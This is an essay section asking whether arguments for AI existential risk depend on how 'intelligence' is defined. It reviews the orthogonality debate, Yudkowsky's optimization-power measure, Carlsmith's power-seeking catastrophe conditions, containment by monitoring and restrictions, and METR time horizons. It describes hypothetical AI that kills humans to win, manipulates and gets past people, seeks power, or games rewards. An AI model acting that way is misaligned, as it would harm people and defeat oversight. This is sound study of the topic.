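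MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) treats the complaint as a charge of equivocation, which is using one word in two senses within an argument. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, but only if B means the same thing both times. For example, banks lend money and a river has two banks, but it doesn't follow that a river has two lenders. MIRI agrees that a lot of bad futurism makes this mistake, but knows of no case where Bostrom does. It says that the best arguments do rely on vague words, which is a different fault. "Tall" is vague because nobody can say exactly what height counts as tall, but we can still warn tall people about a low doorway.

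MIRI's version of the charge is neater than Cegłowski's, since he never sets out an argument in which "intelligent" changes meaning between premises. But his list of meanings makes it easy to construct one. One could argue that a machine that is good at designing AI will make itself more intelligent, and that a more intelligent machine will be able to manipulate people, so a machine that is good at designing AI will become able to do so. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligent" refers to engineering skill in the first premise and to understanding human behaviour in the second.

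An extra premise can fill the gap, namely that machines which gain one of these abilities tend to gain the other. MIRI gives some evidence that different abilities go together. People are much better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines. Our ancestors built none of these, so whatever makes us good at building them must have evolved for other purposes, and we surely don't have a separate part of the brain for each. This is good evidence that some mental abilities are very general in people. It is weaker evidence about machines, which did not evolve as we did, but the extra premise is a factual claim that someone could test.

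### General and instrumental intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more precise charge of equivocation, and say they are not just complaining about undefined terms. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reduce the risk argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

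In the premise about control, they take "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it. This includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. In the orthogonality thesis, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal without questioning it. If the word changes meaning in this way, the argument fails for the same reason as the argument about the river.

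They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons, so an intellect far greater than ours should be able to do so too. If it is instrumental intelligence, the premise about control looks doubtful. A chess program plays superbly but is no threat, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to take more of that world into account, including the fact that it cannot win if someone switches it off.

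Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who warn about AI think this program might work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but they don't expect it to work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the program's view would stop widening there.

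Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises and that nothing stops the machine from considering moral ideas. But the machine can consider an idea without accepting it, and greater intelligence makes some ideas harder to believe, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. To decide whether another goal would be better, the machine needs a standard, and its only standard is its present goal. If that goal is to make paperclips, the machine will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be the one it has.

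Häggström imagines an exception, in which a stronger AI promises the machine 10^17 paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in sight if it refuses. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. On this account, the line that Müller and Cannon complain about is not arbitrary, because the machine considers whatever affects its goal, which includes the power supply but not the honour of winning fairly.

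Häggström admits that this could fail if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and be compelled to act on. Philosophers dispute every part of this idea, and he doubts it himself, but he concedes that his own reasoning is partly circular because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. He still thinks his conclusion holds, because he is arguing only that there is a risk, and a risk remains unless we are certain that morality works this way.

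Dung questions whether moral knowledge would help. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral understanding, so a superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics without caring about ethics. Some philosophers, known as internalists, hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. In a 2020 survey, 41 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted this view or leaned towards it. But Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalists will conclude that it wasn't making a real moral judgement, which he calls "not comforting".

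Dung also offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a reward and train a system by giving it that reward. The system becomes good at collecting the reward even when the result is pointless. For example, some systems trained on video games circle indefinitely because that earns points. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system with a superintelligence's full range of abilities using any reward they chose.

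These replies answer the charge of equivocation, but Müller and Cannon are right that people change their goals. Häggström attributes this to our confusion about what we want. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. Neither explanation is fully convincing, and an advanced AI's goals might be as unsettled as ours. That would not make it safe, because unstable goals need not be humane, as MIRI says in answer to another of Cegłowski's arguments. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people design or use it badly. The two sides still disagree about whether a very capable machine would revise its goals for the better, but they can discuss that without using "intelligence" in two senses.

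### When the definition decides the outcome

The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated on the Munk Debates podcast whether the pursuit of true AI threatens humanity's existence, with Russell arguing that it does. Much of the debate was about the word "intelligence". Mitchell held that a machine is truly intelligent only if it can work out what people want from incomplete instructions. She said a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task would lack common sense that people have, so we would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as good ones, and that it is very hard to write down everything we care about as a single objective.

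Under Mitchell's usage, a machine counts as intelligent only if it grasps what people mean and acts accordingly. A machine that ruined the world by taking an instruction too literally would therefore not count as superintelligent. But the definition doesn't make such a machine any less likely to exist or any easier to stop.

Mitchell's point is more interesting as a prediction that any machine able to gain control of so much energy would also have the common sense to know that nobody wanted it to. This is plausible, since the machine would have to understand people well to get past them. But it could understand what people wanted without caring about it, as con artists do when they use their understanding of people against them. Russell worries about a machine with that kind of skill, whether or not we call it intelligent.

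## Can the risk be stated without the word "intelligence"?

If Russell's worry applies whatever we call the machine, people who warn about AI could drop the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky proposed replacing it with optimization power, a measure of how strongly something pushes events towards the outcomes it prefers. Other writers list the capabilities that would make a machine dangerous. If either substitute works, the objection's third premise, that the risk argument needs the term, is false.

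### Optimization power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008), Yudkowsky begins with an agent's preference ordering, which ranks every possible outcome from worst to best. He then needs a baseline, the probabilities of those outcomes on the assumption that nothing is optimizing. To score a result, we add up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good as the one the agent reached, and take minus the logarithm to base 2:

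Optimization power = −log₂(baseline probability of doing at least as well)

Each halving of that probability adds one bit. For example, a panel of 20 on-off switches has 2^20 settings, or 1,048,576. Suppose an agent ranks them all, and the baseline makes them equally likely, as if someone tossed a coin for each switch. If the agent reaches the 1,024th best setting, the chance of doing at least as well by luck is 1,024 in 1,048,576, or 2^(−10), so it scores 10 bits. If it reaches the best setting, it scores 20 bits.

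Now suppose the panel tends to drift towards good settings by itself, so that the best 1,024 share half the baseline probability equally.

| Setting reached | All settings equally likely | Best 1,024 share half the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024th best | 10 bits | 1 bit |
| Best | 20 bits | 11 bits |

The two columns have the same final settings and differ only in the baseline. Optimization power therefore depends on the choice of baseline, much as universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which tried to develop the idea in 2023, thought that finding the right baseline was essentially the whole problem. For example, getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert. To build that into the baseline, we must already know which tasks are hard, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

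We also have to know what the agent prefers. Any string of 30 coin tosses would be a 30-bit success for a mind that wanted exactly that string. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Optimization*. Yudkowsky answered that we should attribute a goal to something only when doing so helps us predict it. Someone playing against Deep Blue can predict its victory much more easily than its moves. The "goal" of the coin tosses can't help us predict anything, because we would learn it only from the result.

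### Wealth, effort and easy problems

Hanson also asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which let people achieve unlikely goals too. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot would then have far more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as a number of bits. An optimizer is efficient if it achieves a lot with few resources, and cross-domain if it can do so in many kinds of problem. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. The village idiot is inefficient because he needs a fortune to get his results. Evolution is also inefficient, since it took billions of years of trial and error to produce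 the butterfly.

This answers Hanson's question, but it doesn't provide a measure of intelligence. Tim Tyler, another commenter, had pointed out that the bits don't account for the number of trials, the time taken or the resources used, so the "best" algorithm is usually one that tries every possibility. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by the resources, but in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he admitted that this was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind may be much better designed. He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks one mind above another if it does better with the same resources and leaves some pairs unranked. The same kind of comparison put Machine A above the person and left Machine B unranked.

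Shane Legg had a different objection, that the measure ignores the structure of the problem. A tiny target in a gigantic space is easy to find if everything slopes towards it. One reader gave the example of writing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours are the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can produce one. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is much harder but scores fewer bits, because many more strings qualify.

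Yudkowsky argued that the first task looks easy only because we see the short program at once, and that an agent guessing strings blindly would find it harder than the song. He wanted to distinguish the effort a problem seems to need from the optimization power exerted in solving it. Legg rightly objected that Yudkowsky had offered the bits as a measure of a mind's power, yet a very simple program on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

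The opposite case matters more for the risk argument, because it shows that a low score is no evidence that a system is harmless. Another reader described an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from coming up heads on its next toss. The baseline already gives that outcome a probability of about half, so the AI can score only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then surrounds the sun with machinery to check that the coin is gone. The AI has no preferences about anything else it did, so none of that adds to its score.

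### What the 2023 result proves

The number of bits also doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, and an agent values them at 0, 3 and 4. One plan guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the worst or the best. The first plan has an expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) of 3, and the second has 2. But the first plan scores only 0.58 bits, while the second averages 0.79.

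A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, published three months later, set out six conditions for a better measure:

- It changes smoothly, without jumps.
- It stays the same if we multiply all the agent's values by a positive number.
- It stays the same if we add a constant to them all.
- It is zero when expected utility has not changed.
- It is higher whenever expected utility is higher.
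- Its score for a mixture of two plans is the weighted average of their scores.

The sequel proves that a measure meets all six conditions only if it is expected utility, with some choice of zero point and unit. Such a measure adds little to what we already had. Yudkowsky's bits fail the first, fourth and fifth.

The result still allows a measure of optimization that gives up one of the conditions. One proposal, by Scott Garrabrant, meets the first five but not the sixth. One reader also questioned the fourth and fifth conditions. Robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may pay less than a menial job, but it isn't obviously easier. If optimization power measures how hard a result is to achieve, it need not increase with how much the agent values the result.

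Optimization power has competing definitions, just as intelligence does, but Yudkowsky's reason for introducing the idea does not depend on which one is right. He argued in *Optimization* that the notion of a powerful optimization process is all we need to discuss AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. Hanson's question does not affect this argument, since a machine that gets its way is as dangerous whether it does so through wealth or cleverness.

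The drawback of replacing "intelligence" with "optimization power" is that anyone who does so has to argue separately that better software will lead to control over events. "Optimization power" describes only that control, while "intelligence" suggests a reason why a program that gets better at mental tasks would also get better at controlling events.

### Prediction and steering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, return to the word "intelligence" but define it by the work it does, which is predicting the world and steering it. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines and hamster wheels have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion.

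The supplement argues that we can score predictions objectively. Rewarding a system with the logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer leaves it no incentive to exaggerate. If the reward were the probability itself, a system that is 80 per cent sure of something would earn 0.68 on average by reporting 80 per cent and 0.8 by claiming to be certain, so it would learn to exaggerate. The logarithm also gives the same total whether we ask about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or separately. Since there is only one world to predict, systems that become very good at prediction will tend to agree.

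Steering has no such standard, because a system can steer toward any outcome. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and still want different results. This restates the orthogonality thesis. The additional data and computing power that correct a system's predictions won't by themselves correct its aims.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, calls this definition a sleight of hand in his review for Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026). If intelligence includes steering, he argues, then every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition. Yet an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good prediction sometimes requires experiments, which have to be planned. Chilson seems right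 to answer that a system unable to run experiments will predict some things less well.

But the argument doesn't have to depend on the definition. The supplement allows readers to define intelligence differently elsewhere, adding that "Words are just words." The warning is about systems that steer, and whether companies will build them is a factual question. Chilson accepts that companies are building AI agents but says engineers use traditional methods, which people can inspect, to design the parts that set goals and plan. This is a weak reassurance, because developers now also train the language models themselves to carry out long tasks.

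Replacing "intelligence" with "steering" also avoids the equivocation that Müller and Cannon allege, because "steering" means skill at reaching a goal, whatever it is, in both of their premises. The replacement doesn't resolve their doubt about whether that skill is enough to put a machine beyond human control.

### Lists of dangerous capabilities

The other substitute is to name the relevant abilities. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, takes this approach because safety depends on what systems can do, not how they do it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they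 understand the world well enough to see what they could gain by having power over people.

Carlsmith then gives six conditions for a catastrophe by 2070, with his probability for each if the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
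4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity (40 per cent).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplied together, these give about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

None of the six conditions needs a definition of intelligence. Some of the wording is vague, such as "much harder", and the probabilities are Carlsmith's personal judgements, but Adams's charge of a "type error" doesn't apply. We know roughly what a trillion dollars of damage would look like, so the fourth condition can have a probability. Kelly's point that intelligence has many dimensions isn't a problem for the conditions either, because Carlsmith requires superiority only at some powerful tasks and never combines abilities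 into one score.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also abandon the word, but they are much less alarmed. They argue that the concern should be power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that human power comes mostly from technology rather than biology. People today have much the same brains as people of a few thousand years ago but are far more powerful, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool that adds to that power. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

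Narayanan and Kapoor also treat capability and power as separate. An organisation can use a very capable system without giving it much power by restricting its access, monitoring what it does and building in ways to stop it, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. This is a real alternative to trying to perfect the system's goals, but it depends on organisations keeping their restrictions in place when competitors gain by relaxing theirs, and on the systems being unable to get round them. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Carlsmith about how far AI can surpass people and how well people can contain it, and a definition of intelligence would not settle either question.

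### An argument against a sharper claim

Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) shows what a critic can do once the claim is specific. Benthall narrowed Bostrom's notion of intelligence to particular tasks an agent must perform to reach its goals, and concentrated on prediction, rather than objecting that the notion was too loose to assess. Bostrom's scenario of a machine that rapidly makes itself superintelligent requires the machine to become much better at such tasks by rewriting its own program.

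Benthall models the machine as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a set of hypotheses and updates their probabilities as data come in. A better program can use the data better, but it can't extract information that the data don't contain. Once the program is reasonably good, further progress has to come from more data or better hardware, so the program won't produce an explosion just by rewriting itself. Benthall concludes that fear of an explosion is misplaced and that policymakers should pay attention to who can collect and store data.

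Benthall's argument is a serious one against a machine that improves itself in isolation, but it is weaker against one that can buy computing power or collect data online. It also doesn't establish how far today's programs are from the limit. And a machine could become dangerous through years of ordinary engineering, without explosive self-improvement. None of these objections to his premises depends on how anyone defines intelligence.

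### Measuring how long a task AI can do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks one capability by comparing AI models with people on the same tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the tasks to AI models and estimated how each model's success rate falls as the human time increases. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

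The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and were getting harder to measure. METR can report all this without defining intelligence.

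The trend is more certain than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent.

A 50 per cent chance of success is also a low standard for most jobs, and checkable tasks leave out much of what people do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon at Google.

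METR has begun to test judgement as well. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

The time horizon doesn't cover persuasion or political strategy, which are on Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks. It also doesn't measure whether a model would seek power if it could. A long horizon is evidence for his first condition, that people will be able to build highly capable systems, but his third and fourth conditions depend on what those systems try to do.
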